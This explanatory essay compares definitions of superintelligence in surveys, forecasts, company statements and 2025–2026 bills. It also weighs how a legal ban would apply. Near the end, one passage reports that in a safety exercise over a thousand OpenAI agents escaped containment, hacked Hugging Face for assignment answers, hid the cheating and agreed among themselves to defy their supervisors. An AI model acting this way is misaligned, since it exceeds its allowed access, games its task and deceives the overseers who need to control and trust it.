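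The delay also depends on what counts as HLMI. AI Impacts made its definition much stricter, partly because earlier respondents might have taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance. Under the new definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being allowed on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The plural "machines" means that thousands of specialized programs could together count as HLMI, whereas Müller and Bostrom had described a single machine.

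Suppose a researcher expects machines to match a typical human in most professions by 2040, far surpass everyone in most professions by 2065, do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2070, and be vastly better at all professions by 2075. Her delay is 25 years under Müller and Bostrom's definitions (2040 to 2065) and 5 years under AI Impacts' (2070 to 2075). The fall in the 30-year median from 75 percent to 50 percent between the two surveys therefore does not show that researchers had become more sceptical. The surveys also questioned different people, and the most-cited researchers had already said 50 percent in 2013.

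Because the surveys asked about the delay separately from the date, they showed that the two groups of researchers, in 2022 and 2023, differed on when HLMI would come but hardly at all on what would follow. The combined forecast for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while the medians for superintelligence stayed at 10 and 60 percent.

### How wording moves the answers

A second question in the AI Impacts surveys gives the clearest evidence that wording matters. It asked some participants to forecast "full automation of labor", which the survey defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

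In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. In 2022 the gap was 104 years. If superintelligence is 60 percent likely within 30 years of the point when machines can outdo people at all their work, that period ends in 2077 when dated from the HLMI forecast and in 2146 when dated from the full automation forecast.

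Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who forecast full automation had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought more about physical work or, although the question told them not to, about when employers would replace their staff.

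People may well be more cautious when they think of a specific job that seems hard to automate. The 2016 answers fit this explanation. People who considered occupations gave a median of 50 years for an even chance of automating AI research, while people who considered HLMI directly gave 40 years for every task, including AI research.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. In 2023 the first group put the 50 percent mark 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. In 2016 the median answer from researchers asked when the probability would reach 50 percent was 40 years, but the median answer from those asked for the probability within 40 years was only 30 percent.

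AI Impacts asked the superintelligence question in only one form, fixing the number of years after HLMI and asking for a probability. In the questions about HLMI itself, that form produced later forecasts than fixing the probability and asking for the number of years. If AI Impacts had asked how many years after HLMI it would take for superintelligence to become 50 percent likely, the answers might have implied a shorter delay. Nobody knows which form is more accurate.

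Wording can have a much larger effect on people without relevant training. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with probabilities, so they may be less easily influenced.

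### Later surveys and panels

Several later surveys have asked about something short of superintelligence. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2019 how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity. They changed the definition of HLMI, however, and AI Impacts warns that many of their results are not directly comparable with its own.

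A forecasting tournament in 2022 left the definition of AGI to Nick Bostrom, asking for the probability that he would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave a median of 20.5 percent by 2050, and the experts gave 45.5 percent. The question has a definite answer as long as Bostrom is available to give one, but forecasters have to predict his judgement as well as the technology.

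Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the panel, says that the vast majority of forecasts "fall far short" of warnings from the heads of AI companies about imminent artificial superintelligence. This comparison is the report's own, based on forecasts on many separate questions, and does not give the experts' probability of superintelligence.

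One of the panel's questions came fairly close to describing superintelligence. It described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) quotes the institute's announcement that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance. Such a machine would match or beat the best people in several very different domains, but the description doesn't cover other domains.

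The question, however, asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how probable each scenario was. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, described the problem, and the institute corrected its report. Suppose one expert sees a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and another is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose it. Both would answer 23 percent, although the second expert may be sure that the rapid scenario will not happen.

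In the panel's eighth round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive and what might enable or block it. A date for AGI, like a date for HLMI, does not show how soon a superintelligence would follow.

### How the forecasts have fared

The forecasts for superintelligence can't be tested yet, because the period they cover begins only when HLMI exists. Forecasts for HLMI have barely been tested either. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave it a 10 percent chance by 2022, and respondents to the 2016 survey gave a stricter version a 10 percent chance by 2025. Neither arrived in time, but both forecasts had put the chance of that at 90 percent.

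The AI Impacts surveys also asked about particular tasks, and later forecasts for some of them are very different. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. Two years later, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert on their panel saw a 60 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, though their question also counted AI that only gave substantial help.

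Researchers have been too optimistic about some tasks. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in less than six years, but in 2023 researchers still expected this to happen within the following decade. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and researchers in the later surveys placed 15 of them further into the future.

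More recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI systems were doing better on benchmarks at the end of 2025 than most of the panel had expected. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five groups of experts and found that all five had moved their estimates earlier in recent years.

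These errors are a reason to distrust the old dates for HLMI, but they matter less for the delay after it. If machines master mathematics decades early but take longer than expected to do laundry, slow progress in the last profession may postpone HLMI until machines are already far ahead of humans in most others. The remaining step to "vastly better than humans at all professions" could then be short, or it could be long if machines also improve slowly in the professions they mastered last.

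## Definitions in forecasts and company documents since 2023

Since 2023, several papers and forecasts have tried to define superintelligence using conditions that someone could check, instead of words like "greatly". They have more room to do this than surveys, which have to fit the definition into one question. Companies that say they are building superintelligence have mostly defined it more vaguely.

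### From the median to "100% of humans"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places AI systems on a grid of performance and generality, with performance measured in percentiles. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans", and a general system at this level is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

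The scale compares a system only with people who have the skill being tested, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. If a million people have the skill, 10,000 of them may outperform an Exceptional system, but none outperform a Superhuman one. The scale rates Deep Blue and AlphaGo as only Exceptional.

This standard of comparison is clearer than the "humans" in Bostrom's 2014 definition, but the definition drops his requirement of a large margin, so a system slightly better than the best person at each task would be an ASI. The scope is also less definite, because a system has to reach a level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues hesitate to name a percentage, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100. They add that an ASI might have skills no human has, such as communicating with animals.

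Other definitions reuse the top level or raise it. A document on the website of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes superintelligence as more capable at intellectual tasks than "100% of skilled humans". Genewein and colleagues compared an ASI with very large groups of experts rather than individual ones, and suggested that it would also finish the same tasks at least ten times faster.

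They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They rejected it partly because it could set the bar much higher, since people may be able to add something to AI systems that already far outperform them. They also thought it would mislead readers into thinking people were no longer needed, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they found worthwhile.

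*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, also defines it by comparison with groups of people. It describes a superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans" can perform, and as unpredictable "by definition". The essay thus includes in its definition the limit on prediction that Vinge treated as a consequence of superhuman intelligence.

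*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* does the same with Good's intelligence explosion. Its top level requires both a lead over teams of experts and self-improvement that keeps accelerating. A machine that far surpassed every expert but had stopped improving would not qualify, although it would meet Good's own definition.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using human performance as the reference point. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities, and proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns "important" new tasks, including tasks humans cannot do. This measure avoids arguments about which humans a system must outperform, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important, just as someone has to decide which domains are "of interest" in Bostrom's definition.

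### "Vastly better" and "surpassing"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, comes closest to Bostrom's wording. It defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". This definition keeps his large margin over humans and almost all of his scope, but replaces "intellect" with "AI", which excludes enhanced people.

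The paper's executive summary describes superintelligence as "surpassing humans in nearly every domain", leaving out the "vastly" in its definition. A system 1 percent better than people at nearly everything would fit the summary but not the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if it becomes an aggressive bid for dominance, so governments would not have to agree on when a system became superintelligent. If superintelligence itself were the trigger, a state that used the summary's wording would act earlier than one that used the definition.

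### Twice the gap between the best and the typical professional

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has gone furthest in quantifying "vastly". In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* defines an ASI as "vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task", which has the same scope as Good's definition. It gives a number only for an earlier milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median researcher at a leading AI company.

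In December 2025 the group extended this measure to superintelligence in general. Under AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an ASI has to lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, and it needs that lead at "virtually all cognitive tasks". If pro(*d*) is the median professional's score in domain *d*, an ASI needs

p(s,d) ≥ best(d) + 2 × (best(d) − pro(d)).

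Earlier definitions did not specify the margin *m*, which is now twice a gap between humans. Chess ratings and exam marks still have no common unit, but none is needed now because the margin is measured separately in each domain.

Suppose again that the best human scores 100 in each of twenty domains, and that a system scores 200 in nineteen of them and 50 in the last. If the median professional scores 70, the gap to the best human is 30 and an ASI needs 160, so the system passes in nineteen domains. If the median professional scores only 40, the gap is 60 and an ASI needs 220, so the system passes in none. A lower median score therefore makes it harder for a machine to qualify, even though the best human's score hasn't changed.

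Another problem with raw scores is that the result can depend on how a test is marked. If the median score is 70 and the best is 100, the threshold is 160, so a system that scores 150 fails. If the examiners squared every mark, the median would be 4,900, the best 10,000 and the threshold 20,200. The same performance would then score 22,500 and pass.

The AI Futures Project avoids this by using ranks:

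1. Find what share of people the system outperforms, imagining an unlimited number of people like the real ones, as if drawn from parallel Earths.
2. Convert the share into standard deviations above the median, as on a bell curve.
3. Require the system's lead over the best human to be twice the best human's lead over the median.

If the median is at zero and the best human is *z* standard deviations above it, an ASI must be at *z* + 2*z*, or 3*z*. The size of *z* depends on how many people the best human is compared with.

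| The best human is one in | Best human, in standard deviations | ASI, in standard deviations | People as good as the ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 1 in 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁵ |

Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so even the first row describes a level that probably nobody has reached. But a machine would need to be far more exceptional to count as superintelligent in a job that a million people do than in an equally hard job that a hundred people do.

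To prevent this, the AI Futures Project compares the machine with how good the median professional would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. This gives every job the same population. The margin is defined exactly, but nobody can run the experiment, so anyone who applied the definition to a real machine would have to guess how good that professional would be.

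The model also has a more practical condition, that an ASI could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States at the required level, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This excludes cooking and plumbing, and it counts what a system can learn in those three months as well as what it can already do.

The model has a separate milestone for AI that is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would almost qualify as an ASI on the scale of Morris and colleagues, where any lead over those experts, however slight, would be enough. To qualify on the AI Futures Project's scale, it would still have to surpass the best professional by twice the gap between the best and the median professional.

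### A question on Metaculus

To score one another, forecasters need a definition that lets them tell when a prediction has come true. On the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how long superintelligent AI would take to follow a weak form of AGI. The question is older than the other texts, but people were still forecasting on it in late 2025.

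It defines a superintelligent AI as one that can perform any task humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each domain. The tasks include physical ones, such as playing professional football and preparing food. The AI need not do everything itself, since it can design one robot that plays football and another that performs brain surgery. It has seven days to learn or invent any skill it lacks, with internet access and ordinary computing resources.

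This definition is much wider in scope than Bostrom's and does not require the machine to outperform humans. A machine that only matched the best human at every task would qualify, whereas Bostrom requires one that "greatly exceeds" humans. But a machine that far outthought everyone would not qualify if it could not produce a good football robot in a week. The definition compares machines with humans as of 2021, so better tools since then cannot raise the standard.

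The phrase "any task" covers more tasks than anyone could test, however, and under the question's rules "widespread media and historical consensus" determines the date of the first such AI. A forecaster therefore has to predict what journalists and historians who may not know the definition will call superintelligent.

In November 2024 the median forecast on the question by casens was 42 months, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 12 months to nearly 12 years. By October 2025 the median had fallen to 33 months. A companion question about a superintelligent "oracle", usually meaning a system that only answers questions, had a median of 22 months. This suggests that forecasters expected the wider scope of the casens question to add most of a year.

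### How companies use the word

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders published *Governance of superintelligence*. They described superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI might "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

The first phrase sets a large margin above AGI rather than above humans. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A superintelligence would have to be far more capable than such systems. The ten-year forecast describes a weaker system, which needs only to pass expert level in "most domains", and that could mean eleven out of twenty.

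That July OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, to find ways of controlling AI "much smarter than us". The company said it used "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. OpenAI's phrase shares "much smarter" with Bostrom's 1998 definition but omits his "practically every field", so it doesn't specify where AI must surpass humans.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the word for a product. His letter *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) promised everyone an assistant that knows its user well and helps with personal goals, perhaps through a pair of glasses. The letter does not define superintelligence, but on a call with investors that day he defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". This is as broad as Good's definition but omits the word "far". The assistant in the letter would not have to meet that standard, because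 a program can help people with personal goals without surpassing human intelligence. Alexandr Wang, who by then was leading Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which gives a stricter definition.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman described humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wanted such systems to stay within limits and tend to specialize, and gave "medical superintelligence" as an example. The term describes the AI's purpose as much as its ability. Bostrom's definition requires broad ability but no particular purpose, so it could include a machine that wiped out humanity but would exclude one that only practised medicine.

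| Document | Scope | Margin | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance post, 2023 | most domains | far above AGI, or just above experts | a future technology |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023 | not stated | much smarter than people | a future technology |
| Meta, letter, 2025 | not stated | not stated | a product |
| Meta, investor call, 2025 | everything | any lead | a goal |
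| Microsoft, 2025 | possibly one field | not stated | an aim |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | virtually all domains | a clear lead over large groups of experts | a level of ability |

Only the last definition, from the report by Genewein and colleagues, has the same scope as Bostrom's and also requires superiority by a large margin. The loosest use came from the White House, which in September 2026 adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.

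### New theorems and miscounted mugs

By the end of 2026, AI had proved mathematical results that no human had. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time under an outside force. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

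AI clearly did better on these problems than the best humans had. But if mathematicians chose the approach for a given proof and machines carried it out, the candidate for superintelligence was the mathematicians and machines together, not the AI alone.

The same kinds of system still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

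On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. A stricter score measures the chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The five averaged 86 percent on this score. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74. A model that was right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all sixteen right only 85 percent of the time.

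A system can produce superhuman proofs and still miscount mugs, because a proof needs only one successful attempt. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof each time it tries. After a thousand independent attempts, it has almost certainly succeeded at least once, and a proof checker can discard the failures, whereas nothing discards a wrong count of mugs. The score p(*s*,*d*) in a definition could be a system's best result, its average or its worst, and hardly any definition specifies which. Genewein and colleagues come closest to doing so, since they require an ASI to outperform its human rivals "reliably".

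The exam is weaker evidence of human superiority than it appears. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that earlier models had got wrong, and removed those that fewer than three of four people solved. People still answered only 91 percent of the remaining questions correctly on a single try, without calculators or other tools. Nobody tested their consistency. An average person would get sixteen answers in a row right about 21 percent of the time if human errors were independent slips, and 91 percent of the time if people either understood a whole family of questions or did not. The five best models' average of 86 percent is within that range, so they may already be more consistent than a typical person, though probably not than a very careful one.

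Definitions differ on whether such mistakes would disqualify a system that was far ahead of people at everything else.

| Definition | Disqualified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | yes | it covers "all" intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2014 | no | both wordings allow a few exceptions |
| Yudkowsky, on Arbital | yes | the system is neither far ahead nor optimal in every domain |
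| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | probably not | they exempt problems that people already solve almost perfectly |
| Morris and colleagues | unclear | a task people can typically do counts against a system, but the pass mark is probably below 100 percent |
| AI Futures Project | only if the mistakes spoil its work | the practical test covers 95 percent of remote jobs |
| Metaculus | yes, unless it can fix them within a week | it covers "any task" |

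The mistakes are also evidence against efficiency, because people can predict some of them. When the examiners changed a key detail in a famous riddle, models sometimes gave the answer to the original. Such lapses, which include accepting false premises, made up 8 percent of wrong answers. Visual errors made up 73 percent, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with mathematics. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, more reasoning raised the consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

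Even where such mistakes are tolerable, today's AI would meet Bostrom's definition only if it also far outperformed humans in nearly every other domain, from running a hospital to writing a novel.

Some people have nevertheless described superhuman AI as partly here. In June 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had built systems "smarter than people in many ways". As Suleyman uses the term, a superintelligence in medicine could exist before a general one. Genewein and colleagues agree that current models are "already superhuman in many respects", but deny that they are even AGI. The AI Futures Project also places superintelligence in the future. In early 2026 one of its forecasters put even an earlier milestone, the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, at around mid-2028.

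*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses a separate term, "savant", for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. Its diagram shows a savant that leads in two of twenty domains and a superintelligence that leads in seventeen. A pocket calculator is a savant, but the word hardly fits a system that proves theorems, ports large programs between programming languages and finds security flaws. A system with a large lead in ten of the twenty domains would be neither a savant nor a superintelligence.

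## Definitions in campaign statements, bills and government orders

If a law forbids machines that "greatly exceed" humans, a judge has to decide whether a particular machine does, a question philosophers can leave open. Since 2025, campaigners and legislators have tried to define superintelligence so that governments could prohibit or regulate it. Meanwhile, the American president has made "Super Intelligence" the federal name for all AI.

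### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

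A paragraph of context above the call refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", though the call does not define superintelligence. This wording is very close to Bostrom's 2014 definition. The main change is from "humans" to "all humans", which makes clear that the machine has to beat the best people, not just typical ones.

Such wording suits a campaign because people who would put the threshold in different places can all sign. It is harder to use in a law. The signatories want to stop the development of superintelligence, but developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it after training. An inspector who visits during training cannot know whether the finished system will outperform everyone. A law therefore needs to base the ban on something that people can recognize earlier.

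One option is to regulate buildings. A March draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the Statement's demand and proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. It defines a data centre by its buildings, structures and equipment, such as server racks, so an inspector could identify one without knowing anything about the software. But a data centre that could train a superintelligence could also run a translation service, and the moratorium would stop both uses.

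### Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions

About three weeks before the Statement appeared, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had put a much lower threshold into a bill. They introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, in the U.S. Congress on 29 September. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that meets three conditions together, or that someone could easily modify to meet them:

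- **Autonomy:** it can operate effectively on its own "for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- **Performance:** it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- **Self-modification:** it can potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

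The performance condition is easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, which cover nearly all cognitive tasks. The bill's opening section describes AI as advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", and a system at that level would more than meet the condition. The bill therefore relies on autonomy and self-modification to separate a superintelligence from an ordinary AGI. Bostrom's definition requires neither of these, but it does require a machine far more capable than people. Hawley and Blumenthal describe a machine that people might lose control of, even if it is no cleverer than they are.

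Autonomy and self-modification are hard to test for. A "long stretch" could mean a day or a year. To meet the self-modification condition, a system need only "potentially" have a capacity that "could plausibly" defeat human control, and it would be difficult to rule this out for a model that is good at programming.

This vagueness would do limited harm, because a developer's duties depend on whether a system's training took more than 10²⁶ operations, not on the definition. The developer of such a system would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The definition affects only what the department studies. The department would report on whether AI systems might reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including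 nationalization.

But a system can meet one of the bill's two thresholds without meeting the other. If a system met all three conditions after 9 × 10²⁵ operations of training, it would count as a superintelligence, but its developer would have no duties under the bill. The developer of a mediocre model that took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would have to take part. This already matters in practice, since according to Kaplan most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different test for which systems to cover, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

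*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, supports the bill but notes that it does not require developers to disclose anything before they start training a system or using it internally. A superintelligence could threaten everyone at either stage, before the government knew it existed.

### Sanders and Casar's ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence outright. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, define it in two ways, and a system that fits either definition is illegal:

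- **Performance:** it has, or someone could easily modify it to have, capabilities that match or exceed human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks".
- **Disempowerment:** it is capable enough "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

Anyone who develops or deploys such a system could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the agency had rules in place.

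The performance definition repeats much of the wording of S. 2938 but omits the autonomy and self-modification conditions. This makes it much looser, yet the sponsors attach much heavier penalties to it. If the Department of Energy wrongly classified a chatbot as a superintelligence under S. 2938, the result would be a mistaken report, while the same error under the ban could send the chatbot's developers to prison.

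Press accounts describe a narrower ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) refers to AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains" or could destroy humanity. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". A machine that only equaled people would be illegal under "match or exceed" but legal if the test were "exceeds" or "surpass". According to the statement, the bill would also outlaw systems that can subvert shutdown commands. According to the summary, the agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability, which might let the developer keep the rest of the system.

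Legislators in Britain as well as the United States want a ban. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on a British bill with that aim, amid fears that increasingly powerful systems would escape human control.

### From "greatly exceeds" to "match or exceed"

Changing the words one at a time is the easiest way to see how far Bostrom's wording is from the ban's. Suppose again that there are twenty domains, that the best human scores 100 and the typical human 40 in each, and that "greatly" means at least twice as high.

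| Wording | What a system must score |
|---|---|
| "Greatly exceeds" the best humans in "virtually all" domains (one reading of Bostrom, 2014) | 200 in nineteen domains |
| "Match or exceed" the best humans in virtually all domains | 100 in nineteen domains |
| "Match or exceed" typical humans in virtually all domains | 40 in nineteen domains |
| "Match or exceed" typical humans in "most" domains (S. 2938, performance condition) | 40 in eleven domains |
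| "Match or exceed" typical humans in "a broad range" of domains (Sanders and Casar) | 40 in an unspecified number of domains |

The definition in the third row already describes AGI, and the definitions in the last two rows require even less. "A broad range" might not even mean half. For example, someone who speaks twelve of the world's about seven thousand languages knows a broad range of languages.

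The change from the best humans to typical ones depends on interpretation, because both bills refer to "human cognitive performance" without specifying whose. If a court took this to mean the best humans, a system would need 100 instead of 40 in each domain. That would make the ban much narrower, but the system would still not have to outperform anyone.

The next table applies the definitions to some imaginary systems. It assumes that the bills refer to typical humans and that twelve out of twenty domains count as a broad range.

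| System | Statement, 2025 | S. 2938 | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | no | no | no |
| A chatbot that scores 40 in twelve domains but only answers questions | no | no | yes |
| An agent that scores 40 in twelve domains, works alone for months and could rewrite its own controls | no | yes | yes |
| A system that scores 200 in nineteen domains but only answers questions | yes | no | yes |
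| A program that could overthrow a government by hacking but can do nothing else | no | no | yes |

The two systems that only answer questions fall outside the definition in S. 2938 because they cannot act for long on their own, but this exclusion may not hold in practice. Developers often turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting it run, so a regulator could argue that someone could "easily" modify it to meet the autonomy condition. The same change might also meet the self-modification condition if the new agent could edit its own code.

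The hacking program counts as a superintelligence only under the disempowerment definition, which does not compare the system with humans. This definition addresses the danger directly, but whether a system meets it depends on the world as well as on the machine. If governments repaired the flaws that the program exploits, the program would stop being a superintelligence even though its code had not changed. "Undermining" a government is also much easier than overthrowing one, so a system that wrote very persuasive propaganda might meet the definition.

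### Whether a 2026 model would be illegal

Today's leading models prove new theorems and write large programs, though they still make some elementary mistakes. Those mistakes would not exempt them from a ban that covers "a broad range" of tasks. The models meet the performance definition fairly easily if they are compared with typical adults, most of whom cannot program, translate between several languages or pass a law exam. The case is weaker if they are compared with the best humans, because superiority in mathematics and a few other fields may not amount to a broad range.

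American courts usually resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a developer might persuade a judge that "human" means the best humans. But the company's lawyers would be unlikely to advise risking 20-year sentences on that argument.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) mainly objects that AI already in use has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits their bill would ban. The sponsors supplied some of the evidence for this objection. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their announcement cited an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they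 were violating their supervisors' instructions.

That incident matters because the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Agents that hid their cheating have presumably shown a capacity to deceive, as has a poker program that bluffs, unless the ban exempts games.

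Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. He evidently does not want to outlaw every chatbot, but prosecutors would work from the bill's definition rather than his intentions.

Reason's objection shows that "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what the bill forbids. A voter who supports the ban because she imagines a machine far more intelligent than Einstein might be surprised that it covers the program that helps with her tax return. The objection does not show that banning such systems would be wrong, since someone who thinks companies are already losing control of their models could reply that the ban is supposed to cover those models.

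### Why a legislator might choose a low threshold

Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This is a reason to stop development well short of Bostrom's threshold, because a ban only on machines far beyond human ability would not take effect until one existed.

The case for a low threshold is strongest if ability rises in jumps. Suppose three successive models score 30, 60 and 250 in nearly every domain. A ban with a threshold of 200 applies only to the third, which may be able to resist it. A ban with a threshold of 40 also applies to the second, which people can probably still switch off. If scores instead rose five points at a time, legislators could set the threshold much higher and still have time to act.

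Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentences they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear regulation also sets thresholds below the level of danger. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent, although weapons typically use about 90 percent. Inspectors can measure enrichment on an agreed scale, but no instrument measures "human cognitive performance", so a low threshold causes more disputes for AI than for uranium.

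A low threshold also burdens far more people when applied to AI than to uranium, because few people need highly enriched uranium but a very large number use models that might match a typical person across a broad range of tasks. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

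Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause in one country without an international agreement. A low threshold strengthens that objection, because the country with the ban would give up useful systems as well as dangerous ones while its rivals kept both. The sponsors respond by making a worldwide ban the aim of American policy, through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls.

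### Limits that do not mention intelligence

A draft treaty in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a definition much like the disempowerment one. Under the draft, an AI is a superintelligence if its cognitive performance is superhuman enough for it to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft relies on a limit that inspectors can check. It prohibits training that takes more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in S. 2938. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

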